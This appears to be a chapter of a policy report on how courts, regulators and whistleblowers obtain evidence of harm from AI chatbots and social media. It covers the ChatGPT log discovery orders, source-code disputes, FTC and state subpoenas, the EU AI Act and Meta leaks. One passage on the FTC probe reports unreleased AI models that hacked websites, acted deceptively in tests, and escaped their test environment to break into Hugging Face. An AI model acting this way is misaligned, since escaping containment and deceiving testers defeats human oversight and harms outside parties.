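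Wang ordered OpenAI that November, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details. On December 2 she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). According to the National Law Review, she found that three safeguards sufficiently protected users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. She also found that chats without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

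Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he wrote that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". He also upheld her rejection of the search-term proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

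OpenAI's proposal was more reasonable for copyright claims than it would be for claims of harm. Searching for passages from news articles should find most verbatim copying. But a search for "suicide" would miss a user who writes only that everyone will be better off next week, and it would return thousands of irrelevant conversations with students writing essays about *Hamlet*.

The privacy objection is stronger in a harm case, because the conversations that matter most are the hardest to make anonymous. Software can delete a name and phone number, but a woman who has described her job, her town, her divorce and her illness may still be recognizable. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal details. Users' privacy may depend less on anonymity than on the court's power to punish anyone who misuses the logs.

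In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The headline refers to the diary that Greg Brockman had to read from in Elon Musk's lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her finding that a witness OpenAI had chosen to testify for the company was "not sufficiently or properly prepared".

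In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI had forced them to accept the sample of 20 million logs by misdescribing a store of logs that were already searchable and stripped of identifying details. If this is true, the technical obstacle that led to the sample was much smaller than OpenAI had claimed. Lawyers in the injury cases will probably want sworn answers about what searchable copies exist before they agree to any sample.

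### What a sample for measuring harm would need

The 20 million conversations would be a poor sample for measuring harm. Anderson Kill reports that they run from December 2022 to November 2024 and leave out deleted chats, temporary chats and business accounts. The sample therefore ends five months before the April 2025 update and excludes the chats a teenager is most likely to hide from her parents.

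The sample also consists of conversations rather than people. Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, so that the sample contained one in every thousand. A teenager who had 3,000 conversations with ChatGPT would contribute about three, and with identifying details removed, it might be impossible to tell that they came from the same person. That would not matter for copyright, since each copied article counts separately. But if a chatbot harms someone by drawing her away from her friends over six months, the evidence is in the sequence of her conversations.

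A court could measure harm better by choosing users at random and taking several months of each person's history than by sampling separate conversations. At the rate OpenAI published in 2025, about 150 of 100,000 randomly chosen weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. This approach would expose far fewer people than a sample of 20 million separate conversations, but each would lose more privacy because it is easier to identify someone from a long history than from a single chat.

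Researchers would also need to read conversations that the company's software did not flag. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and readers judge 400 of these to be real crises. The readers then check 10,000 of the other 999,000 at random and find two more crises. At that rate, the software missed about 200 crises, which brings the total to about 600. But with only two cases, the number missed could plausibly be from about 25 to 700, so the readers would have to check many more conversations to get a useful estimate.

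The sample should also record which model version wrote each reply, and cover enough time before and after each major update to compare the versions. The order for 88 million older logs is a helpful precedent because the court recognized that a product's behavior before a safeguard was added can itself be evidence. A plaintiff could use the same reasoning to ask for conversations from before OpenAI introduced parental controls.

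Even a good sample may not help an individual plaintiff. In *Griffith v. TikTok*, for example, three people who had never used TikTok sued over the Pixel, code that websites install to send TikTok information about their visitors. After 14 days, TikTok deleted data that it could not match to its own users. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the deletions, but a magistrate judge ordered TikTok to produce a one-day sample. The plaintiffs later rejected a proposal that they pay for the storage they wanted, which would have cost more than $2.5 million.

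In the summary judgment ruling, *Bernadine Griffith v. TikTok, Inc*, Blumenfeld (2024) wrote that most of the evidence came from two days, March 28 and May 21, 2024. The data covered more than 600,000 websites and included several dozen events linked to Bernadine Griffith, one linked to Jacob Watters, and none linked to Patricia Shih. To cover other days, the plaintiffs offered an undated list of pages they had visited, but it couldn't show that a site was using the TikTok Pixel when they visited. Shih lost because there was no direct evidence that TikTok had collected anything about her. MediaPost's *Non-TikTok Users Ask Court To Restore Privacy Claims Over Tracking* reported that the other two also lost and that all three appealed.

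The judges' refusal to order more storage was understandable, since the plaintiffs' own experts valued each person's loss at $93 on one theory and about $10 on another. A court weighing the same storage bill against a death should decide differently. The judges also refused to penalize TikTok for the deletions. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, they saw no reason to think that the deleted data differed materially from the sample. That reasoning works for routine tracking data, which varies little from day to day, but not for rare events. If a teenager had dangerous exchanges with a chatbot on 10 of 200 days, two randomly chosen days would miss all of them about nine times in ten. A company therefore needs to keep an injured user's full log, even if it keeps only a sample of other users' logs.

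### Source code and automated decisions

Logs record what a system did, and source code can show why. One example is FST, a forensic DNA program used in New York criminal cases. It estimated how much more likely a DNA mixture was if the suspect had contributed to it than if he had not. In 2016 a federal judge ordered disclosure of its source code. An audit then found that the program excluded some DNA locations that carried little information, a step its documentation did not reveal. According to Cen and colleagues, this step was later shown to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

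Excluding even a few locations can matter because such programs typically multiply the results from different locations. Suppose most of the locations together make the mixture 10,000 times as likely if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not, while two others each make it half as likely. The correct total is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2,500, but a program that drops the two weak results reports 10,000. The phrase "multiplying the evidence from each location" would accurately describe both calculations.

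Courts have rarely let defendants look for such errors in TrueAllele, a competing program made by Cybergenetics. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to its source code, and in 21 the court refused to compel disclosure. In a 2015 California case, *Chubbs*, the court reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method and that studies had validated it.

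A New Jersey court rejected that reasoning in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that the version used in the case was newer than any version the cited studies had tested. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection in which the defence's expert would take handwritten notes under video surveillance and face an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court instead ordered disclosure under a protective order.

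All three successful requests relied on errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software, so the FST disclosure helped defendants in later cases challenge a different program. But the 21 refusals in 24 cases probably make the prospects for injury suits look worse than they are. Criminal defendants usually have narrower discovery rights than civil plaintiffs. Cybergenetics was also not a party to the prosecutions, whereas the developer is usually the defendant in a chatbot injury case.

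Civil plaintiffs have sometimes obtained all the evidence they needed. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The court ordered the state to disclose the formula, the data behind it and each person's inputs and results. The plaintiffs also asked for any tests of the formula's accuracy and learned that the state had never done any.

Source code isn't always enough to check a program's output. Houston teachers sued over a program that scored them on their students' test results. Their expert saw much more of the code than an individual teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on the data for all the others.

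Source code would reveal even less about why a chatbot wrote a particular sentence. The behavior comes mostly from the model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read them like a program, so experts have to run the model. The ordinary code around the model can still show important things, such as what happens when a message triggers a self-harm flag, whether old conversations enter a new one, and whether the product treats a 15-year-old differently from an adult. The Knight-Georgetown Institute stresses that archived versions of the code matter too, since the current version may not contain the rule that applied on the day of the injury.

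In other cases, the parties dispute whether the software made the decision. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off their care after they left hospital, although their policies promised that physicians and clinical staff would decide. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide. The plaintiffs allege that the error rate is about 90% and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial. If the error rate comes from those appeals, it is weak evidence about denials that weren't appealed, because people with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal.

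UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs were denied nH Predict's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines but won access to the other material they requested, including communications about the program's design and purpose.

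The plaintiffs may not need nH Predict's source code, because they claim that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who would decide coverage. They allege that managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the length the program forecast, and disciplined those who didn't. An email setting that target, or figures on how often physicians overruled the program, would be better evidence than the formula behind the forecast.

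### The circular demand and a proposed test

Companies resist access to AI systems by arguing that the plaintiff has not shown why she needs the material, and that trade secrecy, users' privacy or the cost of producing it should protect it anyway. Cen and colleagues point out that these arguments can create a circular problem, which they call the "privatization of proof". The plaintiff can't explain what is wrong with a system she has never examined, and the company doesn't have to let her examine it until she explains what is wrong.

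Plaintiffs often know less than the defendants they sue, but Cen and colleagues identify seven kinds of access that are especially unequal in AI cases. The table applies them to the hypothetical suit by a teenager's parents over a warm, chatty chatbot. The examples and substitutes in the table do not come from Cen and colleagues.

| Kind of access | What the company has | What the parents might accept instead |
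|---|---|---|
| Model | The version their daughter used | Reruns by a neutral expert |
| Data | Training examples and users' ratings of replies | A search for particular kinds of example |
| Documentation | Launch reviews and reasons for design choices | Sworn testimony from the staff who made them |
| Logs | Every user's conversations and safety flags | A sample without identifying details |
| Expertise | The engineers who built the product | Independent specialists |
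| Computing power | Enough for millions of reruns | Computing time at the company's expense |
| Infrastructure | The software that runs and tests the model | Use of that software on a secure machine |

The paper's most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that fears its model will be stolen can let an expert query it on a secure machine. If the company won't produce its design documents, the parents may be able to learn much the same from extensive testing and a large sample of logs.

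Substitutes can also fail in practice. In the *Times* case, OpenAI let the publishers search its training data only in a "sandbox" on computers it provided. In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, and it blamed the publishers' handling of the system. Under a later compromise, the search used web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles, a method that would miss paraphrased copies posted elsewhere.

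Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for such disputes. It draws on rules judges already apply, but it does not bind any court.

In the first part, a request goes forward only if the judge finds that the plaintiff can't prove her claim with what she already has but could with everything the company has. The parents can use their daughter's chats to prove what the chatbot wrote, but not that its warm design made the dangerous replies more likely. They probably could prove that with the company's access. A request for source code to prove that their daughter had no other troubles would fail, because the code has no information about that.

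The second part compares what the parents want with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of their legal claim. The request passes if

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The benefit is roughly what the parents would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is what the company could lose, weighted by how likely the loss is. In this case the baseline might be permission to question the model version their daughter used, with the same system prompt and settings. If equivalent access would cost the parents $2 million and granting permission exposes the company to an expected loss of $200,000, the baseline ratio of benefit to risk is 10.

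The parents also want several months of logs from 100,000 users. If the whole request has a benefit of $6 million and a risk of $500,000, its ratio is 12, and it passes. A request for their own copy of the weights would fail. Even if the benefit were $100 million, the cost of training a similar model themselves, a 5% chance of a leak that cost the company $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, so the ratio would be 0.2.

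In the third part, the company can propose a less risky alternative, but only if it would serve the parents equally well and keep the ratio at least as good. It might offer to have a neutral expert do the reruns, and a judge should probably accept that. A summary by the company's own engineers wouldn't be equivalent, because they could choose which results to include. The company could even refuse access and let the jury assume the evidence would have hurt its case.

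The first and third parts seem sensible, and a judge could use them now. The formula is less convincing. If the company found a safer way to let the parents question the model, and this cut the baseline risk to $50,000, the baseline ratio would rise to 40. The request for logs would then fail, although the usefulness and risk of the logs would not have changed. A large benefit also need not mean useful evidence. Weights are extremely expensive to reproduce, but the parents may learn nothing from a copy that they couldn't learn by questioning the model.

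The formula also counts only the risk to the company, so the privacy of the 100,000 people whose conversations the parents want to read would matter only to the extent that a breach cost the company money. Wang and Stein weighed users' privacy as an interest in its own right, which is the better approach for chatbot logs.

### What disappears with an old model

None of this helps if the model no longer exists. Developers often change chatbots, sometimes without renaming them, and eventually retire old models. If the company has deleted the version that the teenager used, nobody can find out whether it would have given its worst reply 30% of the time or once in a million, or test whether a safeguard would have prevented it. Her log still proves what the chatbot wrote. Internal tests and other users' logs can show how the version generally behaved, but only in situations that someone tested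 or that came up in use.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the version at issue, even if both have the same name, as the conflicting tests of GPT-5 showed. The defendant in *Pickett* faced the same problem when prosecutors relied on studies of older versions of TrueAllele.

Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with the storage in *Griffith*. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which would cost roughly $500 a year at typical cloud prices. Running the model again is harder, because it may need old software and particular chips, as well as the filters and memory system that surrounded it. Cen and colleagues expect developers to argue that running a retired model is too expensive or not feasible. They suggest that a company could then offer a different kind of access, but no document can fully replace a rerun.

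Deleting a model can also hurt the company. If OpenAI argued that a user had tricked ChatGPT into a dangerous reply, its best evidence would be a rerun in which the same model refused without the trick, but it can't rerun a model it has deleted. If only the system prompt is missing, experts can test several likely versions and report how much the results vary. The missing prompt hardly matters if the harmful reply appears often under all of them. If the reply appears under only some, the company's failure to keep the prompt could decide the case.

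## What regulators can demand

A regulator can demand evidence before anyone sues and can put the same questions to many companies at once, while a judge can order a company to hand over its logs only after someone has sued, and only as far as that lawsuit needs them. American regulators have sent AI companies several broad demands since September 2025, but so far the public has learned almost nothing from the answers. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to test AI models itself.

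### How a demand works

In a memo, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) describes two tools it can use on AI companies. If it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can send a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents, testimony and written answers. To understand a market, it can order companies to file reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

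Neither tool requires an injured plaintiff. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could therefore act on evidence that a chatbot raised the risk of a crisis for millions of users, without proving that it caused any particular user's crisis.

A company that thinks a demand goes too far must ask the FTC's commissioners to limit or cancel it before the dispute reaches a court. A company that ignores a 6(b) order can face daily penalties, starting 30 days after the FTC sends a notice of default.

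The FTC usually keeps documents from its investigations of possible violations confidential unless it uses them in a lawsuit. The U.S. Code exempts these documents from public records requests but lets the FTC share them with Congress and with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. If the FTC brings no case within a reasonable time, the company can ask for its documents back, but the agency may keep copies it has made.

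A private plaintiff can try to get around this by asking the company for copies of everything it gave the agency, but judges don't always allow such requests.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) announced a study based on 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners approved it. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2025) cited press reports as a reason for the study, including reports that employees might have warned their companies that they weren't doing enough to protect young users.

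The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* has 23 numbered requests, many with long lists of subparts. It defines an AI companion broadly enough to include a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Most requests cover the period since January 2022, but those for research have no time limit. A company official must swear to the answers.

The table compares some of the requests with the best-known public evidence on the same subjects, which came from lawsuits, leaks and the companies' own statements rather than from the FTC.

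| What the FTC asked each company for | What the public already had |
|---|---|
| Time spent with the chatbot, by month and age group | OpenAI's statement that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day |
| How often the chatbot produced sexual content for minors, and how the company decided what to allow | Meta's leaked rules and its messages from the New Mexico case, but no rates |
| Research on harm or engagement, including A/B tests | OpenAI's trial with MIT, and its brief account of one A/B test |
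| Safeguards it considered or tested, and why it rejected any | Meta employees' messages about an off switch for parents |
| All documents about staff concerns over harm | Objections from Meta's safety staff, and a few accounts from former OpenAI employees |
| Monthly counts of complaints, by topic and age group | Individual complaints described in lawsuits |

If the companies answered fully, the FTC would have nearly everything a plaintiff's lawyer could want, from seven companies instead of one. But some of the requests could miss the users most at risk. For daily use, the FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. These are more informative than an average, but if only 3% of teenage users spent hours a day on ChatGPT, the FTC would need a higher percentile, such as the 99th, to see it.

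The FTC also put everyone aged 25 or older in one group, so the figures it requested won't show whether an 80-year-old is at more risk than a 30-year-old. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Senate's committee on aging, wrote to the agency in February about the risks of chatbots for older adults and people with disabilities. The figures for minors may be unreliable, because a 15-year-old who told the company she was 20 may be counted as a young adult.

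The companies had 45 days to respond. In June 2026, about eight months after that deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that they were cooperating and that data was already arriving. The order invites companies to negotiate narrower requests, which may explain some of the delay. Ferguson expected to publish a report in 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had chosen only a few companies so that the report would come out before the industry had changed beyond recognition.

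Earlier FTC studies suggest what the public can expect from the chatbot report. The FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on their AI partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later (FTC, 2025). That study covered contracts and investments, which are much easier to summarize than harm to users. A study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, and the report mostly described what "some" or "most" of the companies did without naming them. The chatbot report may well leave out names too, because the FTC has promised to publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so a parent might learn that a company rejected a safeguard but not which company it was.

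### Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic

New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on June 12, 2026, four days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) counted 42 attorneys general in the coalition behind the subpoena. But the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) referred to "several states" and reported that a dozen attorneys general had not replied to requests for details. New York and Colorado are among the coalition's leaders, according to a New York Times report cited in ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

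The subpoena is not public. Besides the records on engagement, minors and older users already mentioned, it seeks documents on advertising, health data and deep learning models, according to the unnamed source quoted by the Miami Herald. The Next Web reports that it also seeks internal policies on safety testing before a release. If that is right, the states could learn what safety testing OpenAI required before it launched GPT-4o, which Florida had to piece together from press reports.

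Before the subpoena, in December 2025, the same 42 states wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI urging them to protect vulnerable users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The letter could matter as evidence, because a company that received it can't easily claim later that nobody had raised the danger.

The FTC began its own investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.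 A spokesperson said it had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These demands have less to do with chatbots' effects on users than the 2025 orders did. They followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests, and those models can't have misled consumers directly because no consumer had used them. But the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as incident records, so it can compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. New Mexico's case against Meta relied on the same kind of comparison.

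The FTC may also ask outside testers for evidence. It planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to a CBS report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Evaluators sometimes see unreleased models under terms that limit what they can publish, and the FTC could subpoena what they left out.

The public learned about the security incidents from other sources. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reporters then learned that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The state subpoena has had no visible results yet either, even in the suits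 eight states brought in October.

### European powers

The European Union's AI Act goes further than US law in letting a regulator test the product. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documentation and other information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, and to the source code.

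The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the duties the Commission would check. That grace period covers GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which was released five days after the cutoff.

Such an evaluation, like the public evaluations of chatbots, could show how a model behaves but not what happened to the people who used it. The Commission also has to connect its questions to the developer's duties under the act, which concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. Those risks might include a chatbot worsening depression among millions of teenagers, but probably not the death of one teenager.

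There seems to be no public record of the Commission using either power on a named model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since it doesn't have to announce a request for information.

The Commission has already applied an older law, the Digital Services Act, to AI products. The act covers platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In March 2024 the Commission asked eight of them how they were managing the risks of generative AI, and in May it sent Microsoft a binding request about the AI features in its Bing search engine. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Condon notes that European regulators have also looked into antisemitic content from Grok.

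The act covered Grok because it was part of X, a designated platform. A chatbot with its own website can fall outside the act, however many people talk to it, unless the Commission designates it or one of its features. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold.

The most useful part of the act may turn out to be the access it gives outside researchers to company data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data, including the results of A/B tests, from designated platforms to study risks such as harm to minors or to mental health. Companies can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers who get the data must publish their results free of charge. Under this system, a psychologist could in principle have asked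 Meta for any tests of individual features, evidence that the plaintiffs' experts in the social media cases lacked.

### Objections to the demands

Companies have some reason to fear that an administration will use subpoenas to punish them. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company pitched its share offering, Curi reported. Ferguson, who co-chairs President Trump's task force on advanced AI, had already accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. All three commissioners who approved the chatbot study were Republicans, because Trump had removed the two Democrats in March 2025.

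On the other hand, OpenAI received the same kind of document demand as Anthropic, and both New York's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican one have pursued OpenAI. Courts also offer some protection. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on X.

An agency's motives can affect whose emails it demands and which ones it quotes, though they don't make the emails any less genuine. They can also lead an agency to do too little. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to generate fake reviews, saying its complaint had unduly burdened innovation. Sending every company the same questions, as the FTC did in the chatbot study, makes favoritism harder, but the FTC still had to choose the seven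 companies, and Anthropic was not among them.

Some of the requests are also far too broad. The FTC asked for details of every reply that a company had linked to a possible harm, including the date and the user's age group. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million of its users showed signs of suicidal planning each week. If it had linked one reply to harm for a tenth of those users each week, a year's list would have more than six million entries. FTC staff would learn more from a random sample of a few thousand replies, because they could read them all.

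Anthropic told investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Companies the size of Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the resources to answer 50 pages of questions. A small nonprofit evaluator like METR might have to take much of its staff off research to answer them. AI companies might also show evaluators less if they expect the government to collect whatever the evaluators see.

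Confidentiality protects trade secrets and users' private conversations, and it probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it is harder to defend when an investigation ends without public action. If the FTC found an alarming experiment in a company's documents and decided not to sue, nobody outside could tell whether it had a good reason. In discovery, the company's opponents read the documents and have every incentive to notice such an experiment and file it in court.

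Ferguson has answered complaints that the FTC is slow by saying it should understand chatbots before it sues anyone. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. That would be more persuasive if legislators could wait, but more than 35 states have already introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. Ferguson himself hopes the study will replace the anecdotes legislators have had to rely on. It would help if the FTC published the figures on use by age group as soon as they were ready, since those need much less analysis than the documents.

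### What one plaintiff cannot do

A regulator can ask every company how many of every 100,000 conversations its chatbot's software flags as crises, and compare the answers. A plaintiff usually sees one company's documents, and a protective order typically stops her lawyers from freely combining them with documents from other cases. If she learns that one chatbot's figure is 170, she can't tell whether that is high.

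The comparison is fair only if the companies measure the same thing. Suppose that at two companies, users are in crisis in 150 of every 100,000 conversations. The first company's software catches 80% of these conversations and wrongly flags 50 others, so the company reports 170. The second company's software catches only 40% and wrongly flags 10, so the company reports 70 and looks much safer because its software is worse at detecting crises.

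The FTC's chatbot orders don't solve this problem. They set common age groups, which makes usage figures roughly comparable. But they define a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect and let each company decide how to detect it, so a company that looks harder for harm will report more of it.

A regulator could make the companies' figures comparable by having each company run its software on the same set of conversations, which clinicians had already labeled. The results would show what share of crises each company's software catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The regulator could then subtract the false alarms from each reported figure and divide by the share of crises caught. That gives (170 − 50)/0.8 = 150 for the first company and (70 − 10)/0.4 = 150 for the second. The test would need hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations to measure false alarms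 this rare. The companies might also have to agree to it, since the FTC's orders cover information they already have.

Even accurate rates wouldn't show which chatbot was more harmful, because different people use them. Lonely teenagers may prefer Character.AI to Google's Gemini and would have more crises with either. Experiments avoid this problem, and a regulator can combine experiments from several companies. Suppose that turning on a chatbot's memory raises the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.165%. A company that tested this on two groups of 300,000 people would miss the increase about two times in three. If five companies ran the same test, the combined groups would have 1.5 million people each, more than the 1.1 million needed to detect the increase reliably. An outside researcher who combined published studies would have to worry that companies had published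 only the reassuring ones, but a regulator can require companies to disclose all their studies under oath.

Section 6(b) also lets the FTC require annual reports, but for chatbots it has asked for only one special report. If companies reported the same figures every year, the agency could see whether crises became more common after companies introduced a feature and less common at those that removed it.

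## What whistleblowers and leaks have shown

Regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers have to request documents without knowing which ones exist. An employee may have written those documents, and can name a relevant study, explain its abbreviations and say which managers discussed it, years before anyone sues. At Meta, one employee's leak in 2021 came before the states' investigation, their lawsuit and the trial.

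### From Haugen's files to the states' trial

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook (now Meta) in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to Congress, The Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The Journal began publishing articles about them that September. The slide with the one-in-three figure on teenage girls' body image drew the most attention.

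Meta responded by publishing slides with its own comments. It pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that in 11 of 12 areas, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. This correction was fair, and readers who saw only one slide could not have made it themselves. But if girls can't tell whether Instagram caused their distress, their reports that it helped are unreliable too.

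Meta also objected that Haugen had not worked on child safety and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. This limits what she could say from her own experience, but it matters much less for the documents, because researchers who studied teenagers wrote them.

Within two weeks of the first articles, the leak led Meta to pause its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In November 2021 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports about Meta's research. Forty-four attorneys general had already asked Facebook that May to drop the children's version, but after the leak the group had a much better idea of which research to demand.

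In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court. Their complaint drew on documents Meta had handed over during the investigation. According to a passage that was at first blacked out, Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Meta accused the states of relying on selective quotes and cherry-picked documents.

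Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, had direct experience of the subjects that Haugen knew mostly from documents. He worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, largely on cyberbullying, and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives the results of an internal survey. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar made the email public in 2023, when he testified to the Senate himself. Meta replied that surveys like this one had led it to create features such as warnings about hurtful comments. The email is still strong evidence that Meta's leaders received a specific warning on a known date.

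The states called Béjar to testify at the trial in Oakland in August 2026. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times. After Haugen's leak, Zuckerberg had written that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety. Béjar called that statement inaccurate. He testified that Meta chose growth and revenue over safety at almost every turn, and that some of its safety features were "designed to fail". He gave the example of Instagram's quiet mode, which mutes notifications only if the user turns it on, and compared it to an air bag that a driver has to switch on before every trip.

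On cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his colleagues had been well qualified and that they had not solved any of the risks he worked on. This helps Meta because it suggests the problems were hard rather than neglected. Meta introduced quiet mode in 2023, after Béjar had left, so he was an informed outsider on that feature. Meta's records of how many teenagers turned quiet mode on would be better evidence than his opinion or the company's.

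Discovery confirmed the main point of Haugen's leak, that Meta's researchers had repeatedly reported problems among teenagers. It also made public important evidence that her files had not. Meta halted Project Mercury before she left, but the public learned of it only from the school districts' brief in 2025. A leak also could not compel executives to testify under oath. Meta settled with the states a week after Béjar's testimony. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Kelly Stonelake, another former employee turned whistleblower, as saying it was worth asking "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

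### Meta's virtual reality research and chatbot rules

In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents about children's use of its virtual reality products. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. The group alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began screening research on young people's safety in virtual reality, and sometimes changed or blocked it. The Washington Post described a November 2021 presentation that suggested doing sensitive research under attorney-client privilege and avoiding words such as "illegal".

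In the most serious allegation, Sattizahn said that a teenage boy told researchers during an interview in Germany that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then had the recording and the notes of this deleted. Meta answered that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This could justify deleting the recording, but Meta could have kept the warning in a note without names. If the deletion was complete, discovery can't recover the interview, and the researchers' memories are the best evidence left.

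Meta also said that the researchers had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division that makes its headsets. That number would be much more useful alongside the number of proposals that lawyers rejected or rewrote.

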